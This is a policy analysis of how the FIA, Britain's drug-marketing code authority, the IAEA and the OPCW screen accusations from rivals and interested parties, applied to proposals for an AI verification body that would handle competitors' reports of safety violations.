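Ferrari supplied the other new evidence, phone records from the Italian police that showed at least 288 text messages and 35 calls between Stepney and Coughlan from 11 March to 3 July. The two men were in contact more often around races and Ferrari's private tests. If they had only been planning to change jobs, they would have had no obvious reason to talk most during race weekends, or to tell McLaren's drivers what Ferrari was doing.

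De la Rosa testified that he had decided not to test the weight distribution because it was too different from McLaren's, and that a tyre engineer had persuaded him not to try the gas. The council found it unlikely that a test driver would make such decisions alone. It also rejected McLaren's argument that the council had to prove actual use of the information beyond reasonable doubt, and held that possession could be enough for a penalty. It concluded that McLaren had gained "some degree of sporting advantage", though it might never be possible to measure how much.

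McLaren lost all its points in the 2007 constructors' championship, the contest between teams. It also had to pay $100 million, minus the income it lost by being excluded. Alonso and his teammate Lewis Hamilton kept their points in the drivers' championship, partly because of Mosley's promise. McLaren had appealed against the July finding but withdrew the appeal, as the FIA International Court of Appeal's *Appeal by the Motor Sports Association (MSA)* (2007) confirms.

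The emails are very strong evidence that McLaren's staff received Ferrari's secrets and wanted to use them. The evidence that McLaren benefited was much weaker, since the council had found no complete Ferrari design on the car and had never accepted the offer to inspect McLaren's premises. It did order an inspection of the team's 2008 car. The inspectors had finished by 7 December, and FIA's *World Motor Sport Council* (2007) announced a further hearing for the following February. McLaren then apologised and acknowledged that Ferrari's information had spread more widely inside the team than it had previously told the FIA. Two days of argument in Paris had not produced this admission, but the inspection did. The FIA then cancelled the hearing.

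### One source for the tip and the secrets

New evidence contradicted Mill's division between an honest tip in March and a private theft in April, because de la Rosa was already asking for secrets in March. The two are hard to separate even within a single message. At the September hearing, Ferrari's barrister, Nigel Tozzi, read out an email that Stepney had sent Coughlan on 14 March, two days before Lowe wrote to the FIA. According to the transcript published by RaceFans (2007), Stepney explained how Ferrari's front floor moved when the car reached about 200 km per hour and how this reduced drag. He ended by promising to tell Coughlan about "another solution" some other time.

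This email described a moving floor while McLaren was preparing to ask the FIA about one, though Tozzi said it plainly had nothing to do with whistleblowing. An engineer who wanted to show that the floor was illegal would have to explain how it worked, and much the same explanation would help McLaren build a faster car. The FIA would have had a use only for help in showing that the floor was illegal, while McLaren could also use help with its own car.

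Stepney's motives therefore mattered less than his choice of recipient. He may have disapproved of the floor device, wanted revenge on Ferrari and hoped for a new job all at once. If he had sent the same email to Whiting, the FIA could have banned the device and no competitor would have learned anything else. By sending it to Coughlan, he began a relationship that each side had reasons to continue after the FIA had dealt with the only real breach. Neale seems to have recognised the danger, since he said he neither understood nor trusted Stepney's motives. But he relied on Coughlan, who was receiving the information, to end the contact.

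### How the FIA handled evidence and secrets

McLaren objected in September that Ferrari might have obtained the Italian phone records improperly. Mosley replied that the council's only concern was whether the list of calls and messages was "accurate and truthful", and he left questions of Italian law to others. This helped the council get at the truth quickly, but every team can also conclude that it may bring evidence to the FIA without explaining how it got it, which is an odd lesson from a case about stolen documents.

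Mill also accused the FIA of inconsistency. Italian courts had convicted two people of industrial espionage after Ferrari data reached Toyota's team, but the FIA had never charged Toyota. He added that if McLaren was responsible for Coughlan, Ferrari should be responsible for Stepney. Mosley called this second point an "Alice in Wonderland" argument and compared it to prosecuting a bank because one of its employees had robbed it. He had no comparable answer on Toyota. Whether the FIA acted on a complaint seems to have depended on the circumstances, which makes it harder for a team to know what it risks.

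The FIA's deputy president for motor sport, who was also a director of Ferrari, attended the council's September hearing but did not vote. Mosley promised to publish transcripts of both hearings, after each team had removed its confidential passages, so that the public could judge whether the hearings were fair. The FIA blacked these passages out, but as RaceFans reported, anyone could read them by copying the text into another document. The FIA had accidentally given every team some of the information that it had just fined McLaren for holding. The readable passages included Coughlan's salary, both teams' work on weight distribution and details of Ferrari's rear brakes.

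### How the drug-marketing code works

British drug companies agree to follow a code of practice written by their trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The code covers activities including advertising to doctors and payments to patient groups. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which the companies fund, enforces it.

A company has to do more than other complainants before the PMCPA will consider its complaint. It must tell its competitor it intends to complain and offer to discuss the dispute at a senior level. If the competitor refuses or the talks fail, the company's chief executive or an equivalent must sign or authorise the complaint, which must name the clauses the competitor allegedly broke. These steps give the accused company a chance to correct an honest mistake, and they prevent a sales manager from starting a case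 that the company's leaders would not defend.

According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, a case preparation manager then decides whether there is enough evidence to proceed. If so, a panel of at least two members, which can't include the manager, judges the complaint. The complainant has to prove that a breach is more likely than not, using the evidence from both sides. Either side can appeal to a board with a legally qualified chair. Up to eight of the board's members are senior drug company executives, but independent members must outnumber them in every case. The PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case.

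Anyone can complain, including an anonymous employee. The PMCPA keeps the names of individual complainants from the company unless they agree to be named. But someone who leaves no contact details can't add evidence when the manager asks for it or respond to the company's defence. In 2025 the PMCPA received 65 such complaints. Seven had nothing to do with a drug company, and only 19 of the other 58 went ahead.

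### Who complains and who wins

The PMCPA received 262 complaints in 2025. Seventy did not concern a drug company, and many of those were about clinics or influencers promoting prescription medicines. Of the remaining 192 complaints, 100 went ahead.

| Source of cases that went ahead | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People describing themselves as health professionals | 68 | 83 | 61 |
| Competing companies | 2 | 5 | 9 |
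| Companies reporting themselves | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Members of the public | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Current or former employees and contractors | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 130 | 119 | 100 |
| Share in which the PMCPA found a breach | 65% | 58% | Not yet known |

Competitors made only ten complaints in 2025, but nine got past the first stage, compared with about half of all complaints against drug companies. That fits the theory that a complaint is more credible when the complainant has to give something up to make it, although the sample is small and companies also employ people who know how to write complaints. The PMCPA doesn't publish the share upheld for each type of complainant, so its figures don't show whether competitors are right more often than doctors or employees.

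By late May 2026 the PMCPA had decided 72 of the 2025 cases and found a breach in 54 (75%). That share may fall as the PMCPA finishes the slower cases, some of which are probably harder to prove.

Complaints from employees and contractors fell from 23 to two in two years, and the reason is unclear. Companies may be behaving better or dealing with problems internally. Employees may also have stopped identifying themselves as employees. The PMCPA classifies complainants by how they describe themselves, and in 2024 it could not confirm the status of 81 of the 83 who said they were health professionals. In 2025 it verified 15 of 61.

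This uncertainty gives companies an obvious way around the rules. A competitor that complains openly has to negotiate first, get its chief executive's approval and risk a charge. It avoids all of this if one of its staff fills in the PMCPA's web form posing as an anonymous doctor. The PMCPA's figures don't show that companies do this, but they would have a reason to, and the PMCPA would struggle to notice. The protection for the accused is that an anonymous complaint still has to include enough evidence to prove a breach.

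### What a complaint costs

Individuals who complain pay nothing, whether or not they win. A company pays if the PMCPA finds that it broke the code, or if it complains about a competitor and loses. In 2025 an ABPI member paid £5,000 for each "matter", meaning each separate allegation, or £13,000 for a matter on which it appealed and lost. Companies outside the ABPI paid £1,000 more per matter.

If a company makes six allegations against a competitor and proves two, and neither side appeals, the competitor pays £10,000 and the accuser £20,000. The accuser would have saved that £20,000 by leaving out the four weak allegations, so the charge discourages companies from padding a good complaint with bad ones. It would do little to deter a large company that expected to gain millions from the competitor's bad publicity, and companies of that size are the ones that could run a campaign of complaints.

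Since June 2025 the PMCPA has also been testing a time limit on complaints. Barring exceptional circumstances, it won't take up complaints about material last used more than two years ago, or about social media posts more than six months old. A company therefore can't hold back complaints about a competitor indefinitely and file them when they would do the most damage, as American drug companies could do with their objections to generics. The rule stopped only three complaints in 2025, and the PMCPA still sent those to the companies concerned so that they could fix any problem.

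### Whether the PMCPA is too lenient

Critics of self-regulation have long argued that the drug industry is lenient with itself. In a 2015 study of Britain and Sweden in *PLOS Medicine*, Anna Zetterqvist, Juan Merlo and Shai Mulinari found that companies kept breaking their own codes and that the charges they paid were a tiny fraction of their sales. Zetterqvist and her colleagues suggested larger fines, more active monitoring and more publicity for rulings.

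The PMCPA's recent figures partly support them. In complaints received in 2024, a company found in breach lost an average of 3.5 matters, which would cost a member about £17,500 at the 2025 rate. The company must also promise to stop the activity and take all possible steps to avoid repeating it. For the most serious breaches, the PMCPA publishes advertisements in the medical press and makes the company contribute £4,000. It can also order an audit, a correction or a public reprimand. In the cases it accepted from 2022 to 2025, it has so far imposed three reprimands and two audits and required no corrections.

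The strongest sanction is suspension or expulsion from the ABPI. The trade body sometimes uses it, as in 2023, when it suspended Novo Nordisk for two years over its promotion of a weight-loss drug. But a suspended company can still sell medicines.

The PMCPA responds that its charges "are not fines" and exist to cover its costs. It also notes that its appeal board has an independent majority and that the parties accepted, or failed to overturn, 98% of its rulings. That percentage is high largely because parties rarely appeal. Of the 40 appealed rulings from 2024 complaints, the board overturned 19. Over two years, accused companies won 35 of their 62 appeals, while complainants won five of their 23. This could mean that the board favours accused companies, or that those companies have better lawyers and choose their appeals more carefully.

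The panel finds a breach in most of the cases it hears, so it is not a rubber stamp. If anything, its funding gives it a reason to be strict, since charges provided more than half of its £3.1 million income in 2025. The better criticism is that a company can lose repeatedly without suffering much. Alex Fell, the PMCPA's chief executive, calls self-regulation "a privilege" that "must continue to evolve", but so far the changes have mainly concerned speed and procedure, not the size of the penalties.

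### The two systems compared

| | FIA in 2007 | PMCPA in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could complain | Teams could query a design, protest against a result or ask for an investigation | Anyone, including competitors and anonymous employees |
| Cost to a company that complained | Mainly lawyers and the risk of exposing its own secrets | £5,000 or more for each allegation that failed |
| Speed | 23 days from Ferrari's complaint to the first hearing, and 72 days to the penalty | An average of 52 weeks for complaints received in 2024 |
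| Heaviest sanction | Exclusion from the championship and a very large fine | Expulsion from the trade association |

The FIA could move quickly because it had one urgent case in the middle of a championship. The PMCPA had 155 open cases at the start of 2025. It hired more panel members, grouped similar cases and cut the number to 81 by December. The online version of the PMCPA's *2025 Annual Report* shows that, among the 2025 complaints it has finished, the most common duration was 32 to 40 weeks. Even that is long enough for many advertising campaigns to end before the ruling. But the delay also makes complaints less useful as a weapon, because a company under investigation can normally carry on until the panel decides. Its accuser therefore gains nothing from the wait, whereas a brand-name drug company gained from holding up a generic.

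Because the council in Paris moved quickly, it ruled before anyone had asked McLaren's drivers what they knew. In July it found McLaren in breach but imposed no penalty, for lack of evidence that the team had used the documents. The council had reserved the right to reopen the case, but it might never have done so if Alonso had not quarrelled with Dennis.

The larger difference is in what each body can find out. The PMCPA depends on what the two sides give it, and if a company declines to accept its jurisdiction, the PMCPA refers the complaint to the government's medicines regulator. This works because much of the evidence in a marketing dispute is public, so a company that objects to a competitor's advertisement can attach a copy. Ferrari could not obtain the emails between McLaren's drivers, and under the PMCPA's rules its complaint about how McLaren used the documents would probably have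 failed for lack of proof. The FIA got the emails because every driver needed its licence to race, so it could promise immunity and also make a threat that the drivers had to take seriously.

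## Accusations between states: nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

Weapons inspectors have much less power over a government than the FIA had over McLaren's drivers. They usually need the government's permission to visit a suspicious site, and they often learn about it from other governments or exile groups that want them to find a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't use peaceful nuclear programmes to make weapons, dealt with three well-known accusations of this kind between 2002 and 2015. In one, an exile group was right about a secret site in Iran. Another relied on forged documents about Iraqi uranium purchases. The third involved a large file on Iranian weapons research, parts of which inspectors confirmed.

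### Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two secret nuclear projects (*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002). One was at Natanz, 25 miles south-east of Kashan. He named the neighbouring village, the builders, the project's director and a front company, Kala-Electric, and gave the company's address in Tehran. He didn't explain what Natanz was for. The other was a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which some reactors need. He also made much broader claims, including that Iran led its part of the world in producing biological weapons, for which he gave no figures or documents.

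The IAEA already knew about both sites. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that the United States had reportedly given the agency the sites' coordinates by about June 2002, and that its staff had begun checking them against commercial satellite images. Lewis thinks someone leaked the information to the exiles, who got some details wrong. In *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012), Gerami and Goldschmidt, who was running the IAEA's inspections at the time, put the American briefing nearly three months before the press conference.

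The exiles' main contribution was therefore publicity, but it was useful. That September, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, could cite the press reports when he asked Iran about the two sites, without revealing what the United States had told him. Iran agreed to an October visit but put it off until February 2003. It then showed him a pilot plant for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Iran had installed more than 100 of the plant's roughly 1,000 planned centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. It was also building a plant next door for over 50,000 centrifuges.

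Building Natanz in secret did not break Iran's agreement with the IAEA. Under the rules in force until that month, Iran did not have to describe a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. The violations listed in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) involved uranium compounds that Jafarzadeh hadn't mentioned. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of them in 1991 without reporting the import, and had later processed some. The IAEA learned of the import from the country that had supplied the uranium, after asking repeatedly.

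Iran admitted that the front company, Kalaye Electric, had made centrifuge parts at a workshop in Tehran, but insisted that it had tested its centrifuges without uranium. The IAEA then found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from Natanz, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran had lied about the tests, and in October 2003 it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye. However, the IAEA later concluded that most of the highly enriched particles, which were the most alarming evidence against Iran, had probably arrived on second-hand parts from abroad.

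### The Niger documents

In January 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, President Bush said that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA had spent months asking for the evidence. In February the American government gave it about a dozen pages of documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo from March, records that a foreign government had supplied the documents and that the Americans had told the IAEA they had doubts about them.

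Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's team on Iraq, needed only a couple of hours to see that the documents were wrong, as he recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. The Independent reported that they had muddled letterheads and dates, and that one bore the name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier. The IAEA also compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, questioned Niger and Iraq, and consulted outside experts. Iraq suggested that an official's visit to Niger in 1999 might have started the story. On 7 March ElBaradei told the United Nations Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", in a statement the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Four days later the CIA wrote internally that it did not dispute this, but the invasion still began on 20 March.

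ElBaradei rejected the specific allegation, but the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) sensibly warned that the forgery did not prove Iraq had never looked for uranium. A British inquiry in 2004 concluded from other intelligence that the general claim was well founded, while American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

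Baute was more troubled that the papers had passed through several governments before anyone stopped them. He suspects that analysts shaped their work to please superiors who wanted proof of an Iraqi nuclear programme. The American warning to the IAEA shows that some officials had doubts, but the story still appeared in the president's speech.

Accusers can also misinterpret genuine evidence. Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets. The IAEA studied design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and traced changes in the tubes' specifications to Iraq's repeated failures to copy an imported rocket. It concluded that the tubes probably had nothing to do with centrifuges.

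### How the IAEA tests a tip

Baute's main test is whether a new claim fits what he calls the "coherent picture". His team had spent years in Iraq and knew its old nuclear programme in detail, so it could often tell when a defector was repeating something that had been true 15 years earlier. If a claim was new and contradicted the picture, the team investigated it. Baute also thinks analysts should always consider that the information may be flawed and look for the flaw. A laboratory may have contaminated a sample, an analyst may not understand the technology, or a third party may be spreading disinformation.

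Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme. That failure is one reason the agency now uses tips from governments. The Niger affair revived some countries' objections to using such tips, although the IAEA itself caught the forgery.

Following up a bad tip did little harm in Iraq, where the Security Council had given inspectors access to any site. They made 237 inspections at 148 locations in under four months, and Baute considered it useful when they found nothing at a site capable of nuclear work. Elsewhere, a demand to visit an undeclared site is close to a public accusation. The IAEA has formal power to demand "special inspections" but has used it against an unwilling country only once, in 1993, when North Korea refused. Because the agency has so few chances to inspect undeclared sites, it has to rely more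 on checking documents.

### The file on Iranian weapons studies

The IAEA received its most difficult tip in 2005. A member state, which other sources identify as the United States, told it about documents on three Iranian projects, which involved processing uranium, high explosives, and redesigning a missile's nose to carry a new payload. The file had more than a thousand pages and included letters, videos and engineering drawings. Someone reportedly smuggled it out of Iran on a laptop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved*.

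The IAEA (2011) described how it tested this material. Its staff questioned the American government about its forensic work and sources. They compared the file with information from more than ten other countries, such as financial records and travel by people named in the file. They also used satellite images, published research, their own inspections and interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. Names, dates and technical details largely agreed, and in November 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible".

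The number of countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because allied intelligence services share information and several may have relied on the same source. The IAEA called its sources independent, but outsiders can't check that. The interviews and inspections are stronger evidence because the agency controlled them.

Iran began answering in earnest only after it reached a nuclear agreement with six major powers in July 2015. In the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), published that December, the agency examined 12 subjects separately. These are some of the results:

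| Allegation | Main check | Conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had a coordinated weapons programme | Iran confirmed much of the information about its organisations | Iran had a suitable organisation before the end of 2003, but later work was uncoordinated |
| Iran had a secret supply of uranium | Inspectors visited a mine and reviewed old accounts | No sign of secret production beyond what Iran had already admitted |
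| Iran developed detonators for a bomb | The agency compared Iran's explanations with the dates of the work | The detonators were relevant to a bomb but also had other uses |
| Iran modelled a bomb on computers | The agency found similarities to papers by Iranian scientists | Iran did so before 2004 and from 2005 to 2009, but the work was incomplete |
| Iran studied how to fit a new payload to a missile | Inspectors visited two workshops named in the file | The workshops matched the file, but no other new evidence had emerged |

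The agency also revised two of its earlier assessments. In 2011 it had reported a gap of 19.8 kg in Iran's accounts of some uranium metal and waste, but after reviewing the figures it decided that the amount of uranium involved was within normal measurement error. It also concluded that one piece of evidence about a device for starting a nuclear explosion was weaker than it had thought.

The workshops' existence is weak evidence that the documents are genuine, because a forger with good information could also have known about them. Iran made this argument, accepting that some of the names and organisations were correct but calling the documents fabrications. The computer models are better evidence because the agency found matching text and measurements in Iranian scientists' published work, which the accuser hadn't supplied.

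The agency had the most trouble with Parchin, a military site where it suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests. It asked for access in February 2012. Over the next few years, satellite images showed Iran covering and rebuilding the main building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground around them. When ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, went inside in September 2015, he found no chamber. Iran claimed it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but samples from the building contained no trace of those chemicals. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

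The agency found that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) notes that the agency had "no credible indications" of such work after 2009. These findings supported the American accusation about the past and weakened fears that the programme was still running. The agency's board then closed the matter, but it resurfaced in 2018, when Israel seized a much larger archive of Iranian documents. The following year, IAEA inspectors found traces of undeclared uranium at a Tehran warehouse that Israel had publicly identified.

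### Whether the accused should see the evidence

Iran complained for years that it couldn't examine the documents. ElBaradei acknowledged in his June 2008 *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency had received much of the file only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran's account of the dispute, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, says Iranian experts had to take notes from a slide presentation. The Daily Star's *IAEA urges Iran to come clean on nuke studies* quotes Iran's envoy asking reporters, "How come we can question a country without giving authentic documents?"

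American officials replied that releasing the documents would endanger their "sources and methods", according to IPS. This was a serious concern, since Iran might have identified the leaker from a single drawing. But someone accused on the basis of a forgery may be the best person to expose it. Months after the invasion, a reporter from The Independent showed the Niger papers to officials in Niger who had never seen them, and one scoffed at the errors.

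Iran also used the dispute to avoid awkward questions. Its 117-page reply in May 2008 concentrated on the documents' form and format. ElBaradei urged the countries that had supplied the evidence to release whatever was not sensitive, and told Iran to explain which facts were true. In 2015 the agency sent Iran detailed questions on each subject and listed the evidence that had prompted them. This gave Iran specific points to answer without the agency having to hand over the whole file.

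The accusers also put pressure on the agency. In his *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA* (2009), ElBaradei rejected claims that he was hiding information about Iran from the board, and complained that some member states had fed these claims to the media. A body that is slow to endorse an accusation can expect the accuser to question its honesty too.

### Challenge inspections

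The IAEA's staff decide what a tip is worth before they act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, does almost the reverse. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless other members quickly stop it:

1. The accuser sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explaining its concern and the evidence for it. The treaty encourages members to ask each other for an explanation first, but doesn't require it.
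2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.
3. The OPCW gives the accused at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The accused must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, but can cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets.
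4. The inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site. The council then considers their report and decides whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its rights. If it did, the council considers whether it should pay some of the costs.

The council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, and 11 members can prevent a block by withholding theirs. Twelve hours is too short to check intelligence, so the council can realistically stop only requests that look absurd from the start. The negotiators evidently worried more about an accused country's friends protecting it than about a few unjustified inspections. They left most of the protection against abuse until after the inspection, when the council knows what the inspectors found.

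### Why nobody has asked for one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though members have had serious suspicions about each other. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of breaking the treaty, Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

The rules against abuse are also an unlikely explanation. An accuser with a plausible case has little reason to fear that 31 countries will vote against it within 12 hours, and a government can easily afford an inspection.

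A better explanation is that accusers fear an inspection would find nothing. An accused country can have about five days' warning before inspectors enter a site. If it removes the evidence in that time, it can present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look. Samples from Parchin suggest that a clean-up doesn't always work. They still contradicted Iran's story, though they didn't prove the original accusation.

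Accusers may also expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return, and some have military sites to protect. The American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which makes it awkward for the United States to insist that others accept one.

Finally, governments have easier options than a challenge inspection. They can discuss their suspicions privately or use the treaty's procedure for asking questions, as 45 members did in 2021 when they asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In Syria, the OPCW set up special missions to investigate chemical attacks, so a challenge inspection often seemed unnecessary. But these missions didn't cover every case. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested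 a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. OPCW inspectors had visited one of those sites, a research centre at Barzah, in November 2017 and had seen nothing that broke the treaty.

Governments have probably made no requests mostly because they fear an inspection would find nothing and because they have easier options, though they rarely say why they didn't do something. The lack of requests also discourages new ones, because the first will attract much more attention than a fiftieth would. Nobody knows whether the council's filter would stop an abusive request, because the council has never had to consider one.

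### How far the comparison with companies goes

Some proposals for AI treaties borrow from these arrangements, but companies, unlike governments, have to obey the courts and regulators of the countries where they operate. Iran could keep inspectors out of Parchin for more than three years, but an investigator with legal powers doesn't need a company's consent. For example, California's attorney general can subpoena a developer's records, and a developer that destroyed them could face penalties for that alone.

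A skipped safety test, by contrast, leaves no physical trace like a uranium particle. The evidence is mostly in logs and emails that the developer controls, and satellite images can show that a developer is building a data centre but not what it does there. No AI inspectorate has the years of detailed knowledge that let Baute recognise an old story. Governments routinely spy on each other and pass what they learn to the IAEA, but a developer that collected a thousand pages of a rival's files in the same way could expect a lawsuit or prosecution.

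Speed is another problem. The IAEA took ten years to reach a conclusion on the Iranian case, and by then most of the work it was investigating was more than a decade old. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the disputed model many times.

The record of challenge inspections may be the least useful part of the comparison, because a developer that wrongly accuses a rival risks some embarrassment and perhaps a fee, whereas a government risks a diplomatic crisis. If developers had the same right to demand inspections, with the same weak penalty for abuse, they would probably use it far more often than governments have.

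## How an AI verification body could screen reports from competitors

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but nobody routinely checks for violations. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, enforcement depends on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Several researchers have proposed organisations to do this checking, mostly under international treaties. Any such body would soon receive reports from developers' competitors and have to decide which to pursue.

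### What the proposals say about rivals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three are technical, such as devices that intercept data passing between chips. The others are whistleblowing programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Whistleblowing could start soonest because it needs no new technology, and the hundreds of people who work on each leading model are all potential whistleblowers. The main risk, according to the paper, is that a government would silence them. It proposes that developers regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control. Each would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Employees could describe a violation and where to look for proof, but couldn't hand over models, data or code.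 To discourage invented claims, the inspectors could pay rewards only for allegations they had confirmed independently.

When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate particular people or sites, and then look at more sensitive material. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that a developer switch off its computers during the investigation. A rival would want to trigger a shutdown because it hurts the accused even if the accused did nothing wrong. Drug companies petitioned the FDA for the same reason, since a petition could hurt a competitor even if it had no merit.

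*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development and do much of the checking themselves, each through its own verification effort. The draft protects anyone with relevant information who reports a violation "in good faith", which could include a competitor's employee. A government that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Any member could request an inspection, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection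 goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council objects.

The draft's articles on whistleblowers, inspections and disputes contain no penalty for a false report. This is a serious gap because the draft also lets a government sabotage or even attack another country's AI facilities, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of a violation. The council would review the attack, but apparently only afterward. The Niger forgeries showed how widely false evidence can spread.

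*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing banned research. One is a signed statement from at least five employees in different parts of a company that no such work is under way. Another is a record of a company's code that the company can't later alter undetected. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse many of these methods, but thinks whistleblowing poses "little risk of co-option". This seems too optimistic for companies, because a rival can recruit an insider, pay her or tell her which files to collect.

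Only one of the proposals, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), starts from real whistleblowers. It covers how to attract reports, not how to process them. At least 27 of its 30 whistleblowers were insiders. On the worry about false reports, Beri and Baker argue that the number of reports matters much less than how many succeed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people. Beri and Baker also suggest that people who already have strong reasons to report wrongdoing, such as auditors, may not need a reward, which would apply even more to competitors.

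Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was an outsider. He worked for a competing investment firm, which had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. He concluded that the returns were impossible and warned the SEC repeatedly from 2000, but the fraud continued until Madoff confessed in 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had been sceptical of Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee nor an investor. An AI verification body that distrusts competitors on principle could make the same mistake.

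### Who can report now

SB 53 created two reporting channels. Employees who work on risk can report to the attorney general with legal protection. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and members of the public, which presumably includes competitors. But an incident has to be something like a loss of control that injures someone, so a skipped test would not qualify. A rival that suspects a skipped test can write to the attorney general like anyone else. Incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the text of the law published by the law firm Sidley, so a rival can't use such a request to see what insiders have said. From January 2027, both offices must publish annual reports, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

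The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblowing channel in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer. Article 89 of the Act also gives companies that build a developer's model into their own products a right to complain to the office, if they set out the facts and the rules they think the developer broke. A start-up that uses one of OpenAI's models could therefore file a formal complaint about OpenAI, but a competitor such as Anthropic generally could only write to the office informally.

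Neither law seems to require a complainant to disclose a commercial interest, as the FDA requires petitioners to disclose who is paying them.

### A procedure for screening

The four proposals say almost nothing about how to handle a company that reports its competitor. The procedure below combines parts of the proposals with rules from drug regulation, the British drug-marketing code, motor racing and weapons inspections. No existing body uses it. It assumes that the verification body can legally demand records.

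1. The competitor names the commitment, the model, the approximate date and the records that would settle the matter. Filing a complaint does not delay anyone's release.
2. A senior executive signs a statement of what the company stands to gain, when it learned of the problem and how it got its evidence. The statement also lists any money, job or other benefit that the company has offered to a source. A proxy has to name whoever is paying it.
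3. If there is an insider, the competitor passes on her contact details and withdraws. Staff who do not deal with the competitor speak to her in confidence and ask whether anyone has paid or coached her.
4. A separate team removes technical details that the investigators do not need. The competitor gets nothing back, including news of what the insider said.
5. An examiner who does not know who complained compares the claim with public documents, the model itself and any records that the developer can't have altered since.
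6. If doubt remains, the body orders the developer to preserve its records and makes the cheapest check that could resolve the question. It goes further only if the results justify it.
7. The developer sees the specific allegation and the evidence, without anything that would identify the insider, and has a fixed time to reply.
8. The body publishes its finding and the competitor's interest, including when it rejects the complaint.
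9. It punishes the competitor only for a statement that the competitor knew was false.

If the verification body is private, American trade secret immunity may not cover the insider's report to it, which complicates the third step. In that case, she should send any documents through her own lawyer to the attorney general, who could then request the originals.

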